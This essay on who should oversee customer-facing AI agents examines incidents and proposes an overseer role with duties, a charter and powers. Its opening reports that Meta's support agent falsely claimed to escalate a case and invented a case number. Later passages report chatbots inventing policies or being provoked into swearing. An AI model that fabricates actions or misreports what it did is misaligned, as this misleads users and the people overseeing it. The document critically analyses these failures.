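Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, wanted Facebook to change the name on his page to his legal name so he could get paid. He told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that he dealt with Meta's AI support agent for days without making progress. He sent dozens of messages and kept asking for a call or email from a human. When he asked whether the agent was really escalating his case, it said it was, promised a reply from a person and gave him a case number. He later asked whether it had made the ticket up. It answered, "Yeah,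 kinda," and said it had generated a fake case ID "to play along and provide a response".

The agent was wrong about its own action, not about a recent event, so an overseer who briefed it every morning on outages and price changes would have made no difference. Mitchell, who dates the incident to April 2026, concludes that the agent had no way to pass the case to a person. That is plausible, but Meta has not explained what the agent could do, and KIRO 7 contacted the company three times over ten days without getting a response. The agent's "confession" doesn't settle the question, because a language model's account of why it wrote something is also generated text and may be invented too. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that chatbots are built to satisfy users, and that by this measure a made-up ticket number is a valid solution if the user is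 satisfied.

A person could have handled Fisk Bennett's request quickly, because it was simple and he had repeatedly asked for a human. There is no sign that anyone at Meta read the conversation in the first few weeks. The name change went through about a month after he first had trouble, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. He thinks the station's interest prompted the change, though the timing could be a coincidence. He has also complained to the state's attorney general.

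Two fairly ordinary measures would have dealt with the false ticket better than supplying situational information. Software can check any case number against the ticketing system before the agent sends it and block the message if the number isn't there. A working escalation rule would have passed the conversation to staff after the first or second request for a human.

### A script from years earlier

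Woolworths, one of Australia's largest supermarket chains, has had an assistant called Olive since 2018. In February 2026, customers who phoned Olive complained that it chatted about its mother. After one customer gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year. A Woolworths spokesperson said that a team member had written the birthday responses several years before to make Olive more personal, and that the company had now removed them because of customer feedback (Free Malaysia Today, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, 2026).

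The Conversation's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* suggests that the remarks came from an old decision tree, a set of fixed rules that predates today's language models. When a customer entered something that looked like a birth date, the system probably matched it to a "fun fact" that somebody had written into the tree. This explanation fits the company's statement, though most people who heard about the mother probably assumed that the AI had made her up. On this account, the agent was following an instruction that had stopped being a good idea long before.

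Any employee who reread the script could have seen that it would sound strange, and deleting it was evidently easy. The reports do not show whether its writer still worked at Woolworths or whether anyone else had taken over the old scripts. The company had a natural occasion to review them in January 2026, when it announced that it was working with Google to let Olive do more for customers, such as planning meals. Nobody has said publicly whether it reviewed them then.

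Olive also gave wrong prices for some basic items. The Conversation treats this as a separate problem and suggests that the language model may have been poorly connected to current price data. If so, the remedy is to improve that connection.

### An automated message on 9 November

KFC Germany's mistake in 2022 is a useful comparison because it involved no language model. On 9 November, its app sent a notification that named the anniversary of the 1938 pogrom, in which Nazis terrorised Jews across Germany and Austria, and then invited customers to treat themselves to chicken with cheese. The company faced an outcry at a time when, AP reported, Jewish groups were already warning of rising antisemitism.

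KFC first blamed an error in its system, in an apology it sent through the app within an hour (Gulf News, *KFC Germany apologises for its 'unacceptable' Kristallnacht promotion*). In a later statement, which it also sent to the fact-checking site Snopes, the company said that it used a "semi-automated" process to create messages from calendars of national observances, and that staff had not properly followed the internal review. Fortune (2022), citing the BBC, adds that a person was supposed to check each message before it went out. KFC suspended its app messages while it investigated.

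The system had the date and name of an observance but no information about which observances are celebrations and which commemorate mass violence. Nearly any adult in Germany would have known the difference, and KFC had a checkpoint at which a person was meant to apply that knowledge. The statement does not say whether a particular employee was responsible for the check that day. It also does not explain how the system could send a message without approval, which a true checkpoint would have prevented.

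KFC could also have avoided the problem by having someone go through the calendar once and remove the days of mourning. That would have taken perhaps an hour, and it would have worked even on a day when the reviewer was ill.

### How the knowledge fails to arrive

These incidents point to four ways a company's knowledge fails to change what its agent does. Three others probably happen, but these incidents do not demonstrate them.

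| Failure mode | Incident | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows a fact but sends it nowhere | Who Gives A Crap; possibly Cursor | Fair. The company knew the right price, though perhaps not that the email was wrong |
| An old instruction stays in force | Woolworths | Good, although nobody seems to have meant the script to be temporary |
| A complaint reaches only the agent | Meta; probably Who Gives A Crap and Cursor | Good for Meta, where the customer asked repeatedly for a person |
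| The software can skip the human check | KFC Germany | Good, from the company's own statement |
| Several teams have a say and none is in charge | None | Reasoning, with some support from surveys |
| Nobody is on duty at night | None | Reasoning alone |
| The owner has left | None; Woolworths is a possible case | Reasoning alone |

Complaints that stop at the agent may be the most damaging of these problems, because complaints are how the company usually finds out about the others. A customer who complains is asking for help, but is also warning the company that something is wrong. A clerk who takes the call can help the customer and mention the odd price to a colleague. An agent may answer the question without passing the warning to anyone. The Who Gives A Crap customer had found the typo and told the company about it in writing, which should have been enough to alert it.

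Contextual oversight itself creates the risk that an instruction will outlive its purpose. In the telecom example, the overseer adds an instruction to tell callers from the district that no router will connect before midnight. Engineers repair the cable, but the instruction stays. The following week, the agent tells a caller whose router is broken to wait until midnight. Woolworths' old script caused the company some embarrassment, but a leftover outage notice would keep people from getting repairs. Someone must therefore remove each fact supplied to an agent once it no longer applies, which is easy to forget after the emergency is over.

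A company can also consult several teams and put none of them in charge. On the evening of the cut cable, the network engineers know about the fault, the contact-centre manager sees the calls pile up, and the IT department can edit the agent's instructions. The legal department wants to approve anything that might sound like a promise of compensation. Each team can reasonably believe that another has told the agent. Even if one speaks up, the others may want a say in the wording, which can delay the update for hours. None of the public incidents shows this happening, but that is weak evidence against it because companies rarely describe their internal discussions after a mistake.

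Survey evidence suggests that this kind of split is common in at least one related area, deciding what an agent may access. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), companies divided that responsibility among security, development, engineering and IT teams, and some could identify no owner. Most could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, and 43% used a shared or generic account for agents. A supervisor at such a company who sees a wrong refund may have trouble finding out which agent paid it or who can stop that agent.

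Lack of night cover matters because an agent keeps working at the same speed after the staff go home. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large American retailer where a mistake in a bot's instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, or more than 3,000 an hour. If an error at that rate began at 10 p.m. and the first supervisor arrived at 6 a.m., it would reach at least 24,000 people. The story comes from a vice president of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, and he did not name the retailer. The cause was a badly written instruction, and nothing suggests it happened at night, so the case shows only how fast an error can spread.

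Companies may rely on agents most when the fewest staff are available. About four years before the Chattermill podcast, Who Gives A Crap built a chat tool mainly for American and British customers, who could not reach its Asia-Pacific support team during their own daytime. This is a sensible use of automation, but it means the agent deals with customers while many of the people who know about prices and deliveries are asleep. The reports do not give the time of day when the agent confirmed the wrong price, so it is unclear whether working hours played any part.

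When an agent's owner leaves, the harm develops slowly. The person who set up an agent often knows why a strange instruction is there and which colleague to call when a supplier changes its terms. The agent keeps working after that person leaves, so the lost knowledge is easy to miss. A successor may not know that a particular rule exists, or may be afraid to delete it.

### Which errors would an overseer have prevented?

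An error comes from missing context rather than fabrication if the agent would not have made it had it received the relevant fact in time.

For Who Gives A Crap the answer is probably no. An agent with the correct price list and an instruction to use it would have had a good chance of spotting the typo. As a complementary measure, CXM recommends that an agent recheck the source system whenever a customer disputes a stated fact, and pass the conversation to a person if it can't. CXM offers no evidence that this works, and a recheck would have helped here only if the agent had access to the right price. But the measure is cheap, and companies can test it before launch by simulating a customer who argues.

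Missing knowledge only partly explains Cursor's case. The bot lacked an explanation for the logouts and made one up. An overseer could have supplied the explanation, but the bot would still have tended to invent confident answers to other questions nobody had prepared it for. Air Canada's chatbot likewise described a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

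Meta's false case number fails the test altogether, as do incidents in which customers provoke the bad behaviour. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery firm DPD, unable to get help with a missing parcel, got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. Knowing more about that day's deliveries would not have stopped the bot from swearing. These cases need automatic checks on what the agent writes. An overseer can stop the agent, as DPD did when it disabled the bot, but only after the first bad message.

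Even where context was the problem, an overseer might not have improved the outcome. Someone with too many conversations to watch, or too little reason to pay attention, can also miss a typo.

The known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Fisk Bennett has more than 100,000 subscribers on YouTube, and Cursor's customers are software developers who share their experiences on public forums. People with smaller audiences or less patience presumably put up with the wrong answer. The public record probably overrepresents funny or outrageous failures relative to those that are only expensive, such as a day of unnecessary technician visits. It also contains almost nothing about times when somebody gave the agent the missing information in time, because those don't make the news. We therefore can't tell from these incidents how often an overseer would help.

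### How common is the gap?

Two figures often appear in discussions of AI accountability, but more detailed accounts of the underlying surveys report both differently. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* says that a third of workers surveyed by Asana, a maker of work-management software, had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem. It adds that, according to Wharton, a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI.

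Asana surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025, according to HR Dive. The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work*, which includes an interview with the head of Asana's research group, describes the question as being about who is responsible when an agent fails. Of the workers, 33% thought that no human was responsible or were not sure who was. Another 22% named the end user, 20% the IT team and 9% the person who built the agent. A worker could know to call the IT helpdesk about a wrong refund and still be unsure who is responsible for it.

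The survey is also only loosely related to customer service. The workers mostly used agents to take meeting notes, organise documents and schedule meetings, and a mistake in meeting notes rarely reaches a customer. A less quoted result is more relevant here, which is that only 19% of organisations monitored how often their agents made errors. The others have to find out about errors in some other way. In customer service, that is often through customer complaints, which may go to the agent itself.

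The Wharton figure comes from Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a survey of 801 decision-makers at companies with revenues of at least $50 million. It found that 60% had a chief AI officer or someone in a similar role. In more than half of those companies, an existing executive had taken on the extra duty. Another 31% planned to create such a role and 7% did not, so 38% lacked one at the time. Companies without one could still have someone in charge of generative AI. Almost no respondents said that nobody was responsible for their company's strategy on it, while 61% named one existing team, 26% a specific executive and 10% several teams.

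The largest companies were the least likely to have a chief AI officer. Only 46% of those with revenues above $2 billion had one, compared with 70% of those below $250 million. The survey measures whether AI is represented in a company's top management, not whether anyone oversees its agents, so it doesn't show that large companies look after their agents less well.

Wharton's follow-up study, *The Adaptive Advantage*, published in October 2026, asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI system. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter chose the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. These answers show that business leaders disagree overall, but not that they disagree within any one company, since each company could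 have a clear rule that differs from the others'.

Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often said they had never thought about it. This is more direct evidence of a gap, though it is only an impression from conversations. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, relays the remark. It also reports that 17% of the managers surveyed let AI work autonomously with monitoring or spot checks, while 48% required a person's approval before the AI's work took effect. For many of them, the question of who briefs an autonomous agent is therefore still hypothetical.

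Results from other 2026 surveys vary widely, largely because the surveys cover different levels of the company. In an IBM survey of more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Only 37% believed their governance was designed to keep up with the spread of agents, as TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports. Of the 3,235 leaders Deloitte surveyed in 24 countries, 21% said they had a mature model for governing agents. In a VentureBeat survey summarised by Enterprise DNA, a training and consulting firm, 17% said no role held formal accountability for AI across the company. The VentureBeat figure is second-hand and deserves less weight.

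These results are compatible, because a board can have a committee for AI risk while nobody on the evening shift knows how to edit the agent's instructions. But none of the surveys covers whether a named person supplies a customer-facing agent with situational information, so the share of companies without such a person is unknown. Researchers could find out by asking contact-centre managers who would tell the agent about an outage tonight, and whether that person could do it without waiting for another team.

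## Who should hold the role, and what are its duties?

People who write about customer-facing agents mostly agree that a particular person should be accountable for each one. They say much less about situations like the evening the cable was cut, when somebody has to get news from the engineers and pass it to the agent.

### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement gives each workflow one named owner. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software vendor Make, argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that a company shouldn't run a workflow without a person's name attached. The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. ITWeb, a South African technology site, also recommends a named business owner, who approves the agent's purpose, limits and acceptable risks while technical teams run the controls. PwC Singapore takes roughly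 this approach with a system that drafts internal reports. According to IMDA, a "use case owner" is accountable for the system's responsible use, and a separate team builds and monitors it.

Other schemes split the job. Intercom's *2026 customer service planning series*, which the customer-service software company published in December 2025, describes four roles. An AI operations lead watches the agent's conversations, sets its limits and decides what to fix. A knowledge manager keeps the articles correct, and a conversation designer works on how the agent talks and hands customers over. A support automation specialist builds the connections that let the agent pay a refund or change an account.

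Metacto, a firm that builds AI systems for other companies, names three owners for an AI workflow. In *The AI Workflow Ownership Model*, Fitkin makes an executive sponsor responsible for funding, a process owner for how people do the work, and a technical owner for the system's reliability. Where a workflow needs them, Metacto adds a reviewer, who approves or rejects the agent's output, and a context steward, who decides which records the agent should trust and how old its data may be.

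*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) includes a table for small and medium-sized companies that assigns one accountable role to each of eight activities. A business owner is accountable for redesigning the process and monitoring quality, an IT owner for connecting systems, and an IT or security owner for responding to incidents. Koch and Wellbrock are independent researchers rather than vendors, but their paper is conceptual and they did no fieldwork.

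| Scheme | Who learns of a new fact | Who tells the agent | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named owner | Not specified | The owner, or technical staff on the owner's behalf | The owner |
| Intercom's four roles (vendor) | The operations lead, from patterns in conversations; the knowledge manager, from product changes | The knowledge manager through articles; the operations lead through guidance | The operations lead, for the agent's performance |
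| Metacto's owners (vendor) | Not specified; the context steward checks known sources | The process owner through procedures; the context steward through the choice of sources | The sponsor for value, the process owner for the work, the technical owner for reliability |
| Koch and Wellbrock | Not specified; the business owner monitors quality | Not specified; the IT owner connects systems | The business owner for the process; the IT or security owner for incident response |

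None of these schemes makes anyone responsible for getting news from another department the same evening. Intercom comes closest. Its operations lead looks for clusters of similar conversations and sudden drops in how many the agent resolves, and two hundred callers from one district would stand out. A lead who was at work that evening could probably tell quite soon that something was wrong. But she could not learn from the pattern that a digger had cut a cable or that the repair would take until midnight. By the time she noticed it, dozens of callers would already have restarted their routers unnecessarily.

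Metacto's context steward works on records rather than overseeing the agent. For example, she might require the agent to ignore any line-status reading more than fifteen minutes old. That rule would not have helped on the evening of the outage, because the reading was recent but wrong.

Koch and Wellbrock's table leaves a gap between the duties of two owners. The IT or security owner handles incident response, but would see an agent working perfectly and might reasonably decide that there was no incident. The business owner monitors quality, but perhaps only from last week's figures. ITWeb describes a similar problem before launch, when the technology team assumes that the business has approved the agent's behaviour and the business assumes that the technology will prevent anything inappropriate.

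Fitkin's most useful rule is to assign each role to a named person, not a department. He supports the three-owner model with a McKinsey survey in which the companies that got the most from AI were about three times as likely as others to have redesigned their workflows and to have senior leaders who took ownership. That correlation doesn't show that three owners do better than one.

*To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes a more senior version of the role, with examples from Salesforce and other large organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, an agent manager sets performance measures, monitors accuracy and bias, audits decisions against policy and oversees retraining. A manager could do all of this well without learning the context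 the agent needs.

Another article in the same journal, summarised in PYMNTS's *The Enterprise's New Hire Is an AI Agent*, recommends a human supervisor for every agent during the rollout and suggests treating new agents like interns until they prove themselves. This makes sense for mistakes that become rarer as a company tests and corrects its agent. But a good record doesn't reduce an agent's need for situational information. After a year of excellent results, it still needs to be given the details of tonight's outage, just as a new agent does.

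### How companies that run agents do it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought its support agent from Intercom and splits the upkeep between two jobs. According to its March 2026 job advertisement, *Support Operations Specialist, AI Agent Management*, the first specialist configures the agent's behaviour, builds its refund and subscription workflows, and connects it to the payment system and the company's status page. Anthropic's *Support Operations Specialist, Content & Knowledge Management* describes the second job, which is to write and audit the articles the agent uses. Each job pays between $131,040 and $165,000 a year, so the company evidently regards this as skilled work.

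Because the agent is linked to the status page, it can tell customers about an incident once engineers publish it, with no work from support staff. For facts that never reach the status page, the team has slower methods. Fin's *AI-first by design*, the vendor's own account of this customer, lists weekly reviews of unanswered questions and quarterly drives to improve content. It also reports that the agent resolves 57% of the conversations it is involved in. A weekly review is a good way to find a missing article about invoices, but it would reveal the missing information about the cut cable days after the engineers had repaired it.

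Intercom's own support department has three parts: one trains and improves the agent, another handles difficult cases, and a third manages staffing and quality. Fin also describes how the department made writing for the agent part of every product launch, aiming for the agent to resolve half of all questions about a new feature from the start. This is probably the best arrangement for changes a company plans itself, such as Who Gives A Crap's price rise, but it doesn't cover unplanned events such as outages.

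OpenAI spreads the work more widely for its agent, which handles refunds and looks up incidents. OpenAI (2025) describes support staff who flag conversations for use as tests, build software that recognises new kinds of request, and feed what they learn back into the knowledge base. "They have an ear to the ground that we don't," says Shimul Sachdeva, an engineering manager there. But in a job advertisement for a support operations lead, OpenAI makes one person responsible for the service that its partners and outside vendors provide, including how good that service is and how much of it is automated.

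These accounts come from the companies or their supplier, and they describe how an agent improves over months. They contain almost nothing about handling problems that arise in a single evening. Even the claim that a dedicated post raises performance has little evidence behind it. Intercom reports that Dotdigital's agent had been stuck at about 2,800 resolved conversations a month for three months when the company created a specialist post to improve it, but does not report the results.

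Software may soon do much of this upkeep. In May 2026 Intercom renamed itself Fin and launched Operator, an AI agent whose only job is to manage the customer-facing one. As *Intercom, now called Fin, launches an AI agent* (2026) explains, Operator is for the staff who update knowledge bases, investigate failed conversations and study dashboards. If it works well, a company will need fewer hours from its operations lead and knowledge manager. But Operator can use only what is already in some system, so it is likely to miss many of the same facts as the agent it manages, and a person will still have to take calls from the network control room.

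### A job or a skill?

MindStudio argues that supplying context is a skill rather than a role, and one that everyone who works with AI agents should develop. There is good reason for this view, since no single person knows which clients dislike automated emails, why a supplier is losing patience and what the engineers are doing tonight. In one of MindStudio's examples, an agent drafts an accurate letter to a supplier about a late payment. The employee who reviews it knows that the supplier has already put up with several delays, and rewrites the letter as a personal acknowledgement.

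The example works because the person who knows the fact also sees the agent's draft. This is often the case in a small office where the agent assists staff, but rarely when an agent talks to customers by itself. That difference is the main argument for a named job. Intercom adds that nobody in an existing support operations, quality assurance or front-line management job naturally takes on the work.

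A fact that emerges overnight in another department is a hard test for both views. Suppose the telecom company also has an agent that pays refunds. At 2 a.m., a payments engineer discovers that the card processor is reporting some refunds as failed although the money has gone out. The agent relies on those reports and pays the refunds again. ITWeb warns of nearly the same mistake, in which an agent retries a timed-out payment without checking whether the first attempt succeeded.

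If the company has relied on training everybody, the engineer may well understand the danger, but she still has to know that the refund agent uses this processor, find out who can stop the agent, and decide that it is her job to wake that person. If the company let every employee edit the agent's instructions, she could act at once, but so could a colleague who had misread an alert. Neither of them would have any particular reason to remove the instruction afterwards.

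Naming someone on a page is not enough by itself. If an agent starts issuing duplicate refunds at night and the named person is the head of customer service, she will be asleep, and the engineer will never have seen the page. The company will know who must explain the refunds in the morning, but no one will have stopped them.

The company needs to make receiving context someone's job and give the people who have that context a much smaller duty to pass it on. Somebody must be reachable at 2 a.m. and able to pause refunds, and the engineer must know that she is expected to call, but she doesn't need a general talent for supervising AI. Fin describes a similar arrangement for its knowledge management, in which one person coordinates the work and support staff, product managers and engineers contribute. ITPro insists on a named owner but accepts that the work may not need a new job title, provided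 that someone spots the problem and the process owner can act.

IMDA suggests denying an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable. The refund agent could, for example, refuse to repeat any failed payment until a person has approved it. This would have stopped the duplicates, but only if somebody had thought in advance to make failed payments a checkpoint.

Even sensible people can handle customer calls badly when nobody has told them about an outage. In September 2025, a failed network upgrade at the Australian telecom company Optus disrupted calls to triple zero, the country's emergency number, for about 14 hours. According to AAP, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect. Some customers rang the Optus call centre, where people, not an AI agent, took the calls. An independent review by Kerry Schott, quoted in The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*, found that nobody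 had told the call centre about an outage, so its staff looked for a fault in the caller's phone or the nearby network. The call centre did not escalate reports from five people that their emergency calls weren't working.

A named overseer might have had little to pass on that night. Optus and its contractor Nokia took about 13 hours to understand the problem, and staff at the operations centre attributed the early alerts to the upgrade. But the overseer could at least have known that an upgrade was under way. For someone who knew that, five reports of failed emergency calls should have been enough reason to ring the operations centre, and the reports would have made the alerts much harder for staff there to dismiss. An overseer should therefore pass information from customers to engineers as well as from engineers to the agent.

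### Which department should it sit in?

The department that hears a fact first is often not the one that can act on it. The service team hears complaints before anyone else, and its supervisors know what customers are likely to ask next. With current tools, the team can often change the agent too. Anthropic, for instance, advertised for someone who can work with integrations without needing an engineer for every change. But the service team tends to learn about faults and price errors late, from customers. Intercom says the agent's owner usually works in support operations, though Intercom sells to heads of support, so its customers may not be typical.

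A product team knows about launches, new prices and changed terms well before customers do. In IMDA's example of how to divide duties, product teams build, test and monitor agents. They would make good overseers for planned changes, but most of them work office hours and are usually more concerned with the next version of the product than with that evening's calls.

The technology department is the first to hear of outages, may have staff on duty all night, and can switch off a tool. Its staff are less likely to notice that an email to customers contains the wrong price, and they aren't the right people to decide whether the company should honour that price.

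A vendor can repair the software and may supply night staff, but it learns of events inside the company last, if at all. Koch and Wellbrock advise small companies to "buy the commodity capability, own the process intelligence". A company can rent the model, the connectors and the monitoring tools, while its own people decide what counts as a correct resolution and when to block a payment. The Optus review gives some support for caution about relying on a vendor, since Nokia gave the early alerts only cursory attention. But Optus gave them no more, so keeping the work in-house doesn't guarantee that alerts will be properly examined.

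The service team is probably best placed to hold the role for refunds, as long as the other departments are required to notify it. For broadband faults, a network control room with night staff may be better, at least outside office hours. These are judgements based on who receives the relevant information and who can act on it, and nobody has measured how well either arrangement works.

### Duties from launch to handover

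The overseer starts before launch by asking experienced staff what they know that isn't written down, and asking each department which of its facts could make the agent's answers wrong. Some of what she learns belongs in the knowledge base. The rest goes into a list of things that change without warning, with the name of the person who would know first. She should also watch the agent in what Koch and Wellbrock call shadow mode, where it processes real or realistic cases alongside the staff but cannot affect any customer. Their 90-day plan allows more than three weeks for this. When a clerk and the agent reach different answers, the overseer can ask what the clerk knew.

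At the start of each shift, the person in this role reads the note from the previous shift and checks what is due to happen that day, such as a mailing or a network upgrade. They remove any temporary instruction that no longer applies and read the conversations that the agent passed to staff, since several similar ones may be the first sign of trouble. Before going home, they write down which instructions are still in force and tell the next person.

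The part-time arrangements that vendors recommend leave most of the agent's hours uncovered. Intercom suggests assigning each of its four roles to someone for five to ten hours a week at first, then making the roles full-time once the AI handles 50% to 70% of incoming questions. At first, the four people would spend a total of 20 to 40 hours a week on the agent, which may be talking to customers for all 168. That is enough time to improve the articles, but for the remaining hours the company needs someone who can be reached while doing other work.

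During an incident, the overseer first confirms the fact with whoever discovered it, because a wrong outage notice would lead the agent to tell customers with broken routers to wait. Then she tells the agent, or pauses the affected action if she doesn't yet know enough to tell it anything useful. She gives the same information to the staff who take over calls, so that customers don't get conflicting information from them and the agent. She also reads a few new conversations to check that the agent's answers have changed.

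When an agent makes an error, MindStudio recommends asking what context it lacked before anyone rewrites its instructions. This is a good habit, although it would not have explained Meta's invented case number, which was not caused by a missing fact. It also helps to sort errors as Intercom does, sending missing or incorrect articles to the knowledge manager, faulty actions to the automation specialist, and problems with the agent's behaviour to the operations lead. The overseer should also find the other customers who got the same wrong answer, since most of them will not have complained. At OpenAI, support staff turn strong and weak conversations into tests that run continuously, so somebody is more likely to notice if the same fault returns.

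None of the four schemes describes what should happen when the overseer leaves the post. Koch and Wellbrock recommend a register of agents with regular reviews of their owners, which would at least reveal when a name was out of date. For a proper handover, the successor should also get a list of current instructions with the reason for each, a list of errors still under investigation, and an introduction to the people in other departments who call when something breaks. A few shared shifts would help, because the person leaving will have forgotten to write down some of what she knows.

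### A one-page assignment for a refund agent

Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page charter for each agent, covering its purpose, users, data sources, permitted and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. The page below is a similar charter for the overseer of the telecom company's refund agent. The company and the people are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
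| Workflow | Refunds by the customer-facing agent, up to $200 without approval |
| Workflow owner | Diane Foley, head of customer service |
| Overseer | Helen Marsh, service shift supervisor |
| Deputy | Colin Reid, service shift supervisor |
| Hours of cover | Monday to Friday: Marsh 08:00–16:00, Reid 16:00–midnight. All other hours: the duty manager in the network control room, by name on the rota |
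| Sources to watch | Payments status board, engineers' fault log, marketing's mailing calendar, queue of disputed refunds |
| Payments must notify | On-call engineer: any refund with a wrong status, immediately |
| Networks must notify | Duty manager: any outage likely to lead to credits, as soon as an engineer confirms it |
| Marketing must notify | Campaign manager: any email about prices or offers, one working day ahead |
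| Legal must notify | Contracts lawyer: any change to refund terms, before it takes effect |
| Overseer may | Pause refunds; add a temporary instruction with an end time. Changes to refund terms go to Foley |
| End of shift | Written note of every temporary instruction in force |
| Date of review | 1 March 2027, and whenever a person named here changes job |

The notification entries name a post within each department for the same reason Fitkin wants names in his charter. If the page listed only "Payments", an engineer who found a fault could assume her manager would make the call.

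The page also shows a weakness in the company's cover. Marsh and Reid are on duty for 80 hours a week, which leaves 88 to a duty manager whose main job is the network. The company can't reasonably expect him to know the refund terms, so at night he should mostly just pause refunds and leave a note for Marsh. A smaller company with no night staff could have its agent take refund requests overnight and pay them in the morning, though some customers would have to wait a few hours.

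Before launch, everyone listed on the page should walk through a failure together. ITWeb suggests starting with a customer who disputes an action, money the company must recover, or a change to the wrong record, and then asking who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent. The duplicate refunds would make a good example. If the agent pays 40 refunds an hour overnight, at an average of $60, and wrongly repeats a quarter of them, the company loses $600 an hour, or $3,600 between 2 a.m. and the start of Marsh's shift at 8. If the duty manager pauses refunds at 2.15, it loses $150. No single payment comes near the $200 checkpoint, which is why ITWeb recommends that controls also consider the running total.

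The group then follows the call. The engineer looks up the duty manager's number, which may ring a desk phone in an empty office. The duty manager tries to pause the refunds and may find that nobody gave him a login. Next, somebody asks what the agent should tell customers while refunds are on hold. In the morning, Marsh has to identify the customers who were paid twice, and Foley must decide whether to ask for the money back. If Foley would want to consult the finance director first, the finance director's name should be on the page too.

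A daytime tabletop discussion will reveal missing names but may not show whether anyone answers the phone at night, so the company should also make at least one real call at night. Koch and Wellbrock's plan sets aside two weeks for a supervised trial with customers, during which the company tests escalations and the switch that shuts the agent down. After the Optus outage, the Schott review recommended incident management exercises for staff, and Information Age reports that Optus accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations.

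## What authority does the role need, and who answers for mistakes?

The one-page assignment for the telecom company's refund agent gives its overseer, Helen Marsh, only the power to pause refunds and add a temporary instruction. But her duties also include finding out what happened, putting it right for the affected customers and keeping the fault from coming back. If she lacks the power to do one of these things, she can't perform that duty, and she may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

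### Six powers and one refund fault

The duplicate refunds are a useful test of the role's six powers. The card processor wrongly reports some payments as failed, so the agent repeats 10 of its 40 refunds an hour, which costs the company $600 an hour. The table removes one power at a time and assumes the person on shift has the other five.

| Duty | Power it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
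| Find out what is wrong | Obtain facts from other departments | Marsh knows that some refunds are duplicates but not which. The payments team puts her question in a queue with a two-day reply time |
| Tell the agent | Issue a temporary instruction | Refunds stop, but the agent goes on promising callers that the money will arrive in three days |
| Limit the damage | Pause the agent or one of its tools | The duty manager has to wake Diane Foley, the workflow owner. If that takes 45 minutes, the company loses another $450 |
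| Undo mistakes | Reverse an action | Second payments still waiting in the processor's queue go out, although Marsh could have cancelled them |
| Put things right for the customer | Pay compensation | The pause holds up a genuine refund, and the customer's bank charges her $35 for an overdraft. Marsh can only apologise |
| Keep a known fault from returning | Refuse a launch | On Monday the product team raises the agent's limit from $200 to $500, as planned, while the processor's reports are still unreliable |

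A notification list covers only part of the first power. It requires the payments engineer to call when she sees a wrong status, but Marsh may notice the problem first, when two customers mention that they got their money twice. Marsh then needs to look at the payment records herself or ask someone who is required to answer within minutes.

A person can justify a pause while still quite unsure that anything is wrong. Suppose each delayed refund costs the company $2 in extra calls and lost goodwill. An unnecessary pause delays 40 refunds an hour and costs $80. If the fault is real, a pause delays the 30 genuine refunds and costs $60, while carrying on costs $600. With a probability p that the fault is real, pausing is cheaper when

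80(1 − p) + 60p < 600p

which holds once p is above about 0.13. The duty manager should therefore pause refunds even if he thinks the engineer is probably mistaken. The result depends heavily on what waiting costs, though. At $10 per delayed refund the threshold rises to about 0.57, so a company should estimate that cost before it tells its night staff to pause whenever they are in doubt.

Few companies would let a shift supervisor cancel a product release, and they probably shouldn't. Letting Marsh hold the release until Foley decides in writing would be enough. Foley would then have to consider her warning and answer it before she had to oversee a version she had said wasn't ready.

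### Reasons to limit the powers

An overseer's authority to compensate customers most clearly needs a limit, because each payment costs the company money. An overseer who deals with upset customers all day will be tempted to pay them, and the company may not notice small payments until they add up.

Fraud is a more serious worry with an agent than with a clerk. A dishonest clerk can pay a friend one false refund at a time, but a dishonest overseer could tell the agent to accept a particular excuse without evidence and then tell twenty friends what to say. If each friend claimed just under $200, together they would take almost $4,000 in an evening without any refund reaching the $200 checkpoint. The usual protection is to have one person write an instruction that loosens the refund rules and another approve it. An instruction that only tightens the rules can take effect at once.

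Discretion also leads to unequal treatment. If Marsh gives $20 to everyone whose refund was late and her deputy Colin Reid gives nothing, customers who call in the evening do worse for no good reason. Staff may also be more generous to callers who are articulate or who complain loudly. A short written scale, such as repaying documented bank charges up to $50, removes most of that variation and still lets Marsh act without asking. Some restraint on judgement may be sensible generally, since the sales planners described earlier often made forecasts worse by changing them without a particular reason.

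IMDA's framework has two rules that help set the limits of this authority. First, people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves, so a supervisor who can approve refunds of up to $200 can't raise the agent's limit to $500. Second, riskier changes should get more thorough review. A small change to the agent's instructions can go through a light review, while a change to its autonomy may need a full one. Under these rules, Marsh could add a sentence about delayed refunds within minutes, but would have to wait for a decision before letting the agent judge disputed refunds by itself.

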